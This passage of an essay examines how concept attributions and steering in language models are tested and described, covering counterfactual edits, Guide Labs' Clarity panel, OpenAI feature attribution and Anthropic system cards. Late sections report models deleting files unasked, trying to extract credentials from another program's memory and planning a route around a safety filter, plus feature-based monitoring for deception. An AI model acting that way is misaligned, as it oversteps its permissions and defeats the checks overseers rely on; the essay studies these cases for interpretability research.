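| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
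| Erasing the concept from the hidden state | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Erasure looks worst, but the researchers tried it only on the symptoms data, where edits by a language model did no better (0.67 and 0.36). The best-performing method had the advantage of using a DeBERTa model trained on the same task. Its error was 0.16 when the model being explained was also a DeBERTa, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, which was not much better than the other matching methods.

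Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they edit text much as people do, so the older benchmark partly rewarded imitation. This is plausible, but the benchmarks also measure different things. In one published pair, changing a nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care. The reference is therefore the total effect of gender, including its effect through the department. An editor who changes only the gender measures the direct effect, and can score badly even if that measurement is perfect. Telling the editing model which other concepts could change didn't help, perhaps because it had to guess how they would change. The error was 0.57, compared with 0.54 with instructions to keep everything else fixed.

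The distinction matters for audits. In the job applicant data, gender affects an applicant's quality only indirectly, for instance through education and work experience, so a model that ignores gender completely can still show an effect of gender. Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o reacts little to demographic concepts, probably because of safety training. That holds for job applicants, but in the violence data, changing race shifted GPT-4o's predictions more than those of any other model they tested.

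### The difficulty of editing one concept alone

A language model with clear instructions for editing a text can still change more than it should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when asked to change only the sentiment of a text. Their paper, *RATE*, studies reward models, which score a language model's responses during training.

Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text twice. Suppose a negative review with typos scores 2. GPT-4o makes it positive and also fixes the typos, which raises the score to 5. It then makes the new version negative again, and the score falls to 3. The original and the first rewrite differ by 3, but that includes the effect of fixing the typos. The two rewrites differ by 2, which is the effect of sentiment alone. Reber and colleagues prove that this second comparison is correct on average if the rewrites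 have the same side effects in both directions and the effect of those side effects on the score doesn't depend on the concept. The method would fail if, for example, positive rewrites were systematically longer than negative ones.

A stricter option is to reject bad edits. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, accept a rewrite only if the target concept changes as intended and no more than one or two others change with it. However, the model they are explaining also writes the edits and labels the concepts, so its labels may miss side effects of its own edits.

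Statistical adjustment avoids rewriting but has a similar problem. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) separate, for example, the effect of humour from that of the optimism that often accompanies it. To do this, they need a numerical description of the rest of the text. The estimate is biased if this description leaves out something important, but if it is very detailed, there may be hardly any comparable texts with and without humour.

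The result also depends on what replaces the concept. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, then asked models which man was generally incompetent. The models nearly always declined to choose. When the text left out the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often picked the man asking for help. When the text swapped their wealth, making the man asking for help rich, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick him as with the original text. Removing the concept suggests that mentioning wealth made the models cautious, while swapping it tests whether they treat rich and poor people differently. Setting an activation to zero inside a model resembles removing the concept rather than swapping it.

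### Scoring the words of a single prompt

ConceptX, a method that Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) present in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, applies text edits to one prompt and a free-form answer. It treats each content word in the prompt as a concept, a much narrower meaning than usual. The method keeps a random selection S of these words and either deletes the others or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms. The model answers the altered prompt, and a second network converts the answer into an embedding that represents its meaning. The selection's score is the similarity between this embedding and that of a target text t, usually the original answer:

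v(S) = cos(Emb(f(S)), Emb(t))

A word's importance is the average score of selections that include it minus the average score of those that don't.

The researchers tested this on 240 instructions that invite stereotypes and end with "You are a woman" or "You are a man". ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases, while TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores every token, did so in under 10%. ConceptX may do better partly because it skips words like "the" and so has fewer candidates to rank.

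Skipping such words can also lower a method's score. In another test, the researchers deleted the top-ranked word from film reviews and measured how far the predicted sentiment moved. For Gemma 3 4B, the shift was 0.333 with TokenSHAP and 0.252 with the neutral-word version of ConceptX, which can't select "not" or "no". For Mistral 7B, ConceptX scored slightly higher, at 0.253 to TokenSHAP's 0.236. Asking GPT-4o mini to name the responsible word gave 0.417 for both models. But a separate classifier measured these shifts, so a method can score well by finding the word that carries the sentiment, even if the explained model didn't rely on it.

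Similarity of meaning is also a poor measure when an answer depends on one detail. "I would book the Harbour Hotel, because it is quiet" and the same sentence about the Central will probably have similar embeddings. A word that switched the recommendation could therefore get a low score.

### Choosing internal concepts by their effect

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, search for concepts that have a causal effect on a model's predictions. Their method, HI-Concept, fits a small set of directions to the model's hidden states, with an added training term that favors concepts with a high impact, defined as the average change in the prediction when the concept is removed. Other methods look for directions that can reproduce the model's predictions, and may find some that merely accompany the directions the model uses.

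In a test on BERT models that sort news articles into four topics, removing a concept had an average impact of 0.058 with this term and 0.029 without it. Both versions reproduced 99.9% of BERT's predictions. Two sets of concepts can therefore summarise a model equally well even when removing a concept from one set has twice the average impact.

The higher number is not strong evidence that HI-Concept found the real causes, because training rewarded the quantity that the test measures. The removals also take place in a reconstruction of the hidden state, so they don't show how BERT would respond if the idea were missing from the article. Zhao and colleagues also asked four people to pick the words that caused each of 100 predictions. HI-Concept gave these words about twice the score that an earlier method did. This makes its explanations easier to accept, but people can't see which words BERT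 used.

### A concept in the text and a variable of the same name

The word "quiet" in a prompt and a variable called "quiet" in a model can have different effects on the output. Swapping the descriptions of the two hotels may switch the recommendation without changing the variable's contribution, which doesn't depend on which hotel is quiet. Conversely, if we delete "quiet" from a description that also mentions thick walls and a remote valley, those details may keep the variable active. The variable can then contribute a lot even though the edit has almost no effect.

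Text edits capture every way the words affect the answer, including through information that leaks through variables with unrelated names. But they don't show which variables were involved, and they test only the concepts someone thought to change. Contributions can point to a concept nobody suspected, and calculating them doesn't require an alternative text.

Researchers have started to connect the two approaches. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) trains a module to edit a model's hidden states so that the model behaves as it would on a counterfactual text. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much the edit at each token matters, then checks these estimates by removing selected edits and rerunning the later layers. This can show where an internal change is enough to change the behaviour, although the model may process the counterfactual text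 itself differently.

Researchers could make a simpler comparison with a model that has a concept layer, such as Steerling-8B. They could give it pairs of restaurant reviews that differ only in how they describe the service, each followed by the same unfinished summary sentence, and record the logits of "good" and "bad" as the next word. They could then compare the change in the gap between these logits with the change in the contribution of a concept for service. If the gap changed a lot but the contribution barely changed, the contribution would be a poor guide to how much the service mattered.

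## Concept shares read as reasons in audits and products

Few chatbot users will edit their prompts and rerun the model to check whether a concept mattered, so most will rely on the description that comes with the attribution. A developer can describe the same contribution as a number added to a score, a cause of the answer, or the model's reason for giving it, and each description needs more evidence than the one before.

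### Concepts beside the answer

In June 2026, Guide Labs gave invited users access to Clarity, a chatbot that runs on the instruction-trained version of Steerling-8B. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a panel next to the conversation that lists concepts and similar training passages. When nothing is selected, the panel lists the most common concepts in the chat, and clicking on a passage shows its concepts. Plant and Guo call the concepts the features "the model uses to reason". When a question about African fauna brings up "Wildlife", they comment that we would expect the model to be thinking about wildlife.

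"Wildlife" is a sensible label for that answer, but a reader could have chosen it without knowing anything about the model. It doesn't explain why the answer neglected fish, for example. Plant and Guo fix that omission by amplifying a concept called "Marine Sea Life". The new answer is about fish, and the panel lists many aquatic concepts. This shows that steering can change the subject of an answer. The new list adds little, since simply asking about fish would probably have produced a similar one. Plant and Guo acknowledge that a different prompt can often achieve the same result as amplification. They expect suppression to be more useful, because prompts are less reliable at keeping something out.

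### From a neutral description to a hiring decision

Their example of suppression starts with asking a chatbot to describe a computer scientist. The answer is very male-centred, and Plant and Guo worry that a model that "thinks computer scientists are men" might make poor hiring decisions about women. They suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", and the next description is gender-neutral. They conclude that we can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring.

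In the demonstration, a person without access to the training process changed the language of an answer by choosing a named concept, without changing the prompt. This could be a practical tool for someone who drafts job advertisements.

Suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" gives much weaker evidence about what caused the first description. Plant and Guo don't explain why they chose this concept, whose name doesn't mention gender, even though Guide Labs' concept library includes labels for demographic references. The concept may promote words such as "man" and "guy" along with "engineer" and "expert". Suppressing it could then produce a neutral text by discouraging nouns for people in general, regardless of what made the first text male-centred.

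The comparison also uses only one text from before the change and one from after it. Suppose the model writes a male-centred description 60% of the time and a neutral one otherwise. Even if suppression had no effect, a male-centred text followed by a neutral one would occur in 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of such comparisons. Fifty descriptions with suppression and fifty without would show its effect much more reliably. Suppressing other concepts of similar strength would show whether this one's effect was unusual.

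Even a reliable effect on descriptions wouldn't settle the question about hiring. Suppose a model reads two applications that are identical except that one is from a man and the other from a woman, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get an interview. For the man, the logit of "yes" is 0.8 higher than that of "no", so the probability of "yes" is 69%. For the woman, the gap is 0.2 and the probability is 55%. Madsen and colleagues' suppression method applies the same logit penalty to every text, so it changes both gaps equally, and the man's gap stays 0.6 larger than the woman's.

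If the penalty lowered "yes" by 0.3, the man would still have a 62% chance of a "yes", but the woman's would fall to 48%. A model that always gives the more likely answer would then reject her. The method also pushes the hidden state away from the concept. This could shrink or increase the man's advantage, and finding out which requires a test on applications.

Such a test would use several hundred pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and compare the decisions with and without suppression. It would also have to check that the model still prefers better-qualified applicants, because a model that rejected everyone would also show no gender difference. A neutral writing style could make discrimination harder to notice, since the explanation of a biased rejection would no longer contain gendered language.

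Anthropic faced a similar gap between examples and applications after its experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that examples like this one led the researchers to a hypothesis about the promise of steering, which they then examined in a separate study of social biases. The computer scientist example likewise gives Guide Labs a reason to test Clarity on hiring, but it is too early to be more confident in the result.

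### Fewer harmful answers, with or without a diagnosis

Guide Labs has better evidence that it can control harmful outputs, because it measured how often they occurred across a set of prompts. *Alignment Without Retraining* describes a two-stage process in which an auditor identifies the concepts and training documents behind a harmful answer, then changes the concepts while the model runs. The test used prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset, in categories such as weapons, self-harm and manipulation. The base model gave harmful answers to 80% of these prompts, and concept control reduced this to 29%.

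This is a large reduction for a method that doesn't change the model's weights, though almost three in ten prompts still led to a harmful answer. Guide Labs also reports that concept control did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuned model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, not Steerling-8B. The difference in results could therefore come partly from the models rather than the methods. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B on the same examples would separate the two effects.

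The bigger problem is that concept control combined two interventions. One suppressed concepts that were active during harmful answers. The other recorded the pattern of concept activations behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposed it on the model's response to the harmful prompt. The second intervention doesn't depend on a diagnosis. It would probably make the model refuse a request for a soup recipe too, so a refusal under the combined intervention doesn't show that the audit found what caused the harmful answer.

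The fall from 80% to 29% is therefore evidence of control, but it doesn't show that the audit identified the right concepts. Guide Labs is also inconsistent about what it tested. In the text it describes combining suppression with response steering, but in a caption it credits "both concept steering approaches" with the reduction, as if each had achieved it separately. If suppression alone had reached 29%, that would be stronger evidence that the audit identified the right concepts.

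*Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), an essay that Guide Labs' chief executive updated in March 2026, omits the refusal pattern. Adebayo writes that Guide Labs can suppress "the responsible concepts" and gives the 80% and 29% figures as the result. A reader would naturally take these figures as proof that the audit had found the causes. The same passage describes training documents as having "driven" an output, although Guide Labs' technical report claims only that the documents resemble it.

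To test the diagnosis, Guide Labs could leave out the refusal pattern and compare three versions of the model: one that suppresses the concepts the audit identified, one that suppresses an equal number of randomly chosen concepts active in the same answers, and one that suppresses none. If the audit found the causes, the first version should produce far fewer harmful answers than the second. The test should also include harmless prompts. Someone has to decide when to impose a refusal, and imposing one on every prompt would eliminate harmful answers but make the model useless. Guide Labs does not report how often its interventions blocked harmless requests.

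### Ranking features and then testing them

OpenAI has used attribution more cautiously, as a way to choose features for experiments. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for features that made a model more likely to misbehave. They could not steer with every feature, because their autoencoders typically have about 2 million. OpenAI researchers had previously compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning and tested the features whose activations changed most. But a feature's activation can change a lot without affecting the behaviour, and this approach requires two versions of the model.

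The newer method needs only one model and some prompts to which it responds well on some attempts and badly on others. For each answer, the researchers estimate how much its loss would rise, meaning how much less likely the answer would become, if a feature had its average value instead of its actual one. With a_t for the hidden state at prompt token t, ā for the average hidden state over many prompts, d_i for the feature's direction and g_t for the slope of the loss, the estimate is

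δ_{i,t} = −(g_t · d_i)((a_t − ā) · d_i)

They average this over the prompt's tokens and subtract the good answer's result from the bad answer's. Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average. If the slope is −0.3 for the bad answer and +0.1 for the good one, the estimates are 0.6 and −0.2. The difference of 0.8 means the feature favours the bad answer over the good one.

Like comparing two logits, taking the difference removes whatever the feature does for both answers. Both answers start from the same prompt, so the hidden states in the formula are identical, and only the slopes differ. The model happened to write the good answer on one attempt and the bad one on another. The feature can help explain why bad answers were as common as they were, but not why a particular attempt produced one.

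The researchers applied the method to a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. They also applied it to a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In each case they took the 100 features with the largest differences and steered with them one at a time, suppressing each in the misbehaving model and amplifying it in a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the new answers.

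Many of the 100 features changed the behaviour in the expected direction. The list also contained more effective features than the 100 whose activations differed most between the two models, and their average effect was larger. The researchers show the typical range of effects from random features for comparison, which Guide Labs' evaluation lacks. The result supports using attribution to shortlist features. It doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, because the estimates rely on a nearly constant slope, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge.

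The same feature came first in both studies. It was also the most effective for steering, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as long political argumentation, but described the texts the model wrote under steering as provocative and aggressive. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature, which fits its effects. An auditor who looked only at the activating texts might have reported that political argument caused both problems.

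Audits can also miss causes by looking only at active concepts. OpenAI had earlier found a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o. Its later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activations fell most after training on bad advice. Several of these represented a helpful assistant, and experiments linked them causally to good behaviour. A panel that lists the concepts active during a bad answer would omit a helpful persona that had become inactive.

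### Features in a system card

AI developers also report this kind of work in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as investigative tools. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview discusses what such features can reveal in much more detail. Anthropic sometimes used gradients to identify important features, but chose many others for what they seemed to represent.

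To monitor training, Anthropic's researchers picked features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts in which a feature was unusually active. They had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. A deception feature can be highly active while a model summarises a spy novel, so its activation alone is weak evidence of what the model is trying to do.

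In a separate investigation, researchers studied destructive actions by a model in coding sessions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. They cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step and let the model continue many times under different kinds of steering. Steering with vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" reduced deliberation and made destructive actions more common. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and a perfectionist or cautious personality had the opposite effect.

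In transcripts where nobody had steered the model, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activations of the positive emotion vectors and lower activations of the cautious ones. Steering shows that a vector can change behaviour, and finding the same pattern without steering makes the case considerably stronger. The evidence still doesn't measure the size of the effect in ordinary use, and it comes from an earlier version of the model that had more of these problems.

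Even a feature's causal effect can be hard to put into words. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was most active when the model suggested tools for doing this. Suppressing the feature made the model continue with the task by ordinary means. But amplifying it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative attitude towards it, and that the attitude has the stronger effect when the feature is strongly amplified.

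A panel might list "unsafe and risky code" with a 30% share beside the attempt to extract credentials. One reader might conclude that the model acted because the risky method appealed to it, and another that it acted despite recognising the risk. The 30% share would be compatible with both conclusions.

In another example from Anthropic, a safety filter had blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion and policy violations were active. A separate tool, which turns hidden states into written descriptions but can invent details, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

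The summary of the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 uses stronger wording. Anthropic writes that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it carries them out. "Aware" could mean that the model represented the rule, represented its own action as breaking the rule, or judged the action to be wrong. The filter example shows that the second can be true without the third, so a summary should specify which one the evidence supports.

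### Causes and reasons

The "relaxed" vector made the model more likely to delete files, but being relaxed is not a reason to delete them. A relaxed person may act hastily, so their mood can help explain why they deleted files, but their reason would be something that seemed to favour deleting them, such as the files being obsolete.

Concept panels tend to blur this distinction because they list topics. On Hacker News, a Guide Labs developer wrote that the model's design provides "the high level reasons" for an answer to a complex problem. Another commenter there imagined a language model that runs an industrial plant and causes an accident by raising the temperature too far. The attribution shows that concepts for temperature and industrial processes were active, so the operator turns down the temperature concept, and the model no longer makes the mistake in a simulation. The commenter doubts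 that a regulator should accept this as proof of safety, since a highly nonlinear model could fail in some other situation.

The example also shows the difference between a topic and a reason. "Temperature" would be active whether the model raised the temperature, lowered it or left it alone. An investigator wants to know why the model raised it. The model may have misread a sensor, or it may have given the production target more weight than the safety limit. These explanations call for different repairs, but the list of concepts is the same for both.

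If acting for a reason requires seeing some good in the action, a system that predicts text may not have reasons at all. There is also a practical objection to saying that it does. When we attribute a belief to a person, we expect it to affect what they do in many situations. Someone who thinks that only men are computer scientists will probably describe computer scientists as men and be biased when hiring them. A model may write "he" because its training texts usually did, yet judge applications fairly, or it may write in neutral language and discriminate. Plant and Guo's inference from a description to hiring works much better for people than for models.

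We often give reasons for what machines do without assuming that they have minds. For example, we say that a chess program moved its queen because a bishop threatened it. This explanation is useful because it lets us make correct predictions, such as that the program would have left the queen alone if another piece had blocked the bishop. Refusing to talk about reasons would also make it harder to ask questions that are important whatever we think about machine minds, such as whether a model deleted files because it took them to be obsolete or because they contained evidence of its mistakes.

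I​f a model treats a fact as favouring an action, the action should depend on the fact in the right way, and also on the goal that makes the fact relevant. Suppose we give a model four versions of the hotel question, changing which hotel is quiet and what the traveller wants. If quietness works as a reason, the recommendations should look like this:

| | The Harbour is quiet, the Central is lively | The Central is quiet, the Harbour is lively |
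|---|---|---|
| Traveller wants quiet | Harbour | Central |
| Traveller wants nightlife | Central | Harbour |

A model that merely associates "quiet" with a good hotel would recommend the quiet one in both rows. A model that favours the name "Harbour" would recommend the hotel with that name in all four cases. If the full pattern held with other hotels and wording, it would be good evidence that the model uses the fact as a consideration for or against a choice.

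Researchers could then look inside the model for its representation of which hotel is quiet, change it without changing the prompt, and check whether the recommendation changes to match. No single concept in Steerling-8B could produce this pattern, because each one always pushes a given word in the same direction.

Given evidence of this kind, it seems reasonable to speak of a model's reasons in a thin sense that leaves open whether it has experiences or sees anything as good. "Cause" is the better word when that evidence is missing, even if steering works perfectly.

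### Explanations read as intentions

People may read a list of concepts as a list of reasons despite a warning in small print. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that explaining behaviour involves both the chain of causes and the intention people see behind the behaviour. They cite a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. They also point out that if a translation system always turns "doctor" into a masculine word, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs. Plant and Guo make a very similar inference in their comment about computer scientists.

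An explanation can describe the causes correctly and still mislead people in other ways. Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a text classifier in which a selector chooses some words from the text and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had considered the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor couldn't have used any others.

But suppose a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting, then says the reviewer was disappointed that it was so short. The selector may have learned that "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews. It then classifies the review as negative because of that word, but passes on only the word "disappointed", which is enough for the predictor to reach the same verdict. A user would see a sensible explanation, but not the word that led to the selector's verdict.

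Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs that such hidden signals are possible in real models. They trained another network to predict a classifier's decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For one classifier of news articles, the network was right 41% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This doesn't prove that the classifier's own predictor used the positions, as they acknowledge, but nothing in the classifier's design prevented it. Leakage can hide information in concept variables in much the same way.

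Making explanations more convincing is not the solution. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it an ethical problem to train a system for plausibility, because users want to understand a decision, even a wrong one, and a plausible explanation may only persuade them to accept it. Adebayo, Guide Labs' chief executive, applied fifteen popular methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture to an image-recognition network whose last layer had random weights, and the results still looked plausible. Clarity should be tested in a similar way, by secretly swapping the names of related concepts and checking whether users notice.

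Jacovi and Goldberg propose starting from what users will take an explanation to mean, and then designing the system to make that true. In their alternative classifier, the model makes its decision from the whole text, then selects words and checks that these words alone lead to the same decision. Users can correctly read the selection as evidence that supports the decision, and the system doesn't present it as complete. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) distinguishes evidence, which has no meaning by itself, from the interpretation that someone gives it. For example, a contribution of 0.9 is evidence, while "The model thinks computer scientists are men" is an interpretation. Checking the arithmetic doesn't make the interpretation more accurate.

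This will matter more if products start to write their explanations in full sentences. Madsen and colleagues hope that future systems will turn ranked concepts into natural-language explanations grounded in the concepts' contributions. Rewriting "quiet, +1.5" as "I chose the Harbour because it is quiet" adds claims about which hotel is quiet and why that mattered. The program that writes the sentence would have to get both claims from somewhere else or make them up.

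Only experiments with users can show whether a panel like Clarity's helps people understand the model or makes them trust it too much, and Plant and Guo report no such experiments. Guide Labs' study of its concept names didn't ask people to predict what the model would do.

A suitable study would show three groups the same answers, giving one the real list of concepts, one a believable but wrong list, and one no list. Everyone would predict how the answer changes after a specified edit to the prompt, and state how confident they are. Suppose people without a list get 60% of the predictions right and are 60% confident on average. If the real list raised both accuracy and confidence to 75%, it would be helping, but if it raised accuracy to 62% and confidence to 80%, it would mostly be making people overconfident. The group with the wrong list would show how much of the added confidence comes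 from having any explanation, even a wrong one.

### Choosing the words

For the panel in Clarity, an accurate heading would be "concepts that added most to the scores of the words in this passage", provided that the list ranks them by contribution. It is less appealing than "the concepts the model uses to reason", but the calculation guarantees it. Stronger claims need other evidence, and the table gives examples with invented results:

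| Evidence | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to one logit | "Quiet" added 1.5 to the score of "Harbour" | The model chose the Harbour because it is quiet |
| Contribution to the gap between two logits | "Sea view" added 0.8 to the lead of "Harbour" over "Central" | The model prefers hotels with a sea view |
| A feature was active during an action | A feature that responds to risky code was active when the model searched for credentials | The model knew that the search was wrong |
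| Steering changed the behaviour more than random features did | Amplifying this feature made bad advice more common | This feature caused yesterday's bad advice |
| Suppressing a feature on the original prompt and rerunning the model many times | With the feature suppressed, the model recommended the Harbour in 30% of runs instead of 80% | The feature was the model's reason |
| Paired texts that differ in one fact | Changing the applicant's gender changed 6% of the decisions | The concept named "gender" caused these decisions |
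| Choices follow both the facts and the goal, and change when researchers edit the model's representation of the facts | The model treated quietness as favouring a hotel when the traveller wanted quiet | The model wanted the traveller to sleep well |
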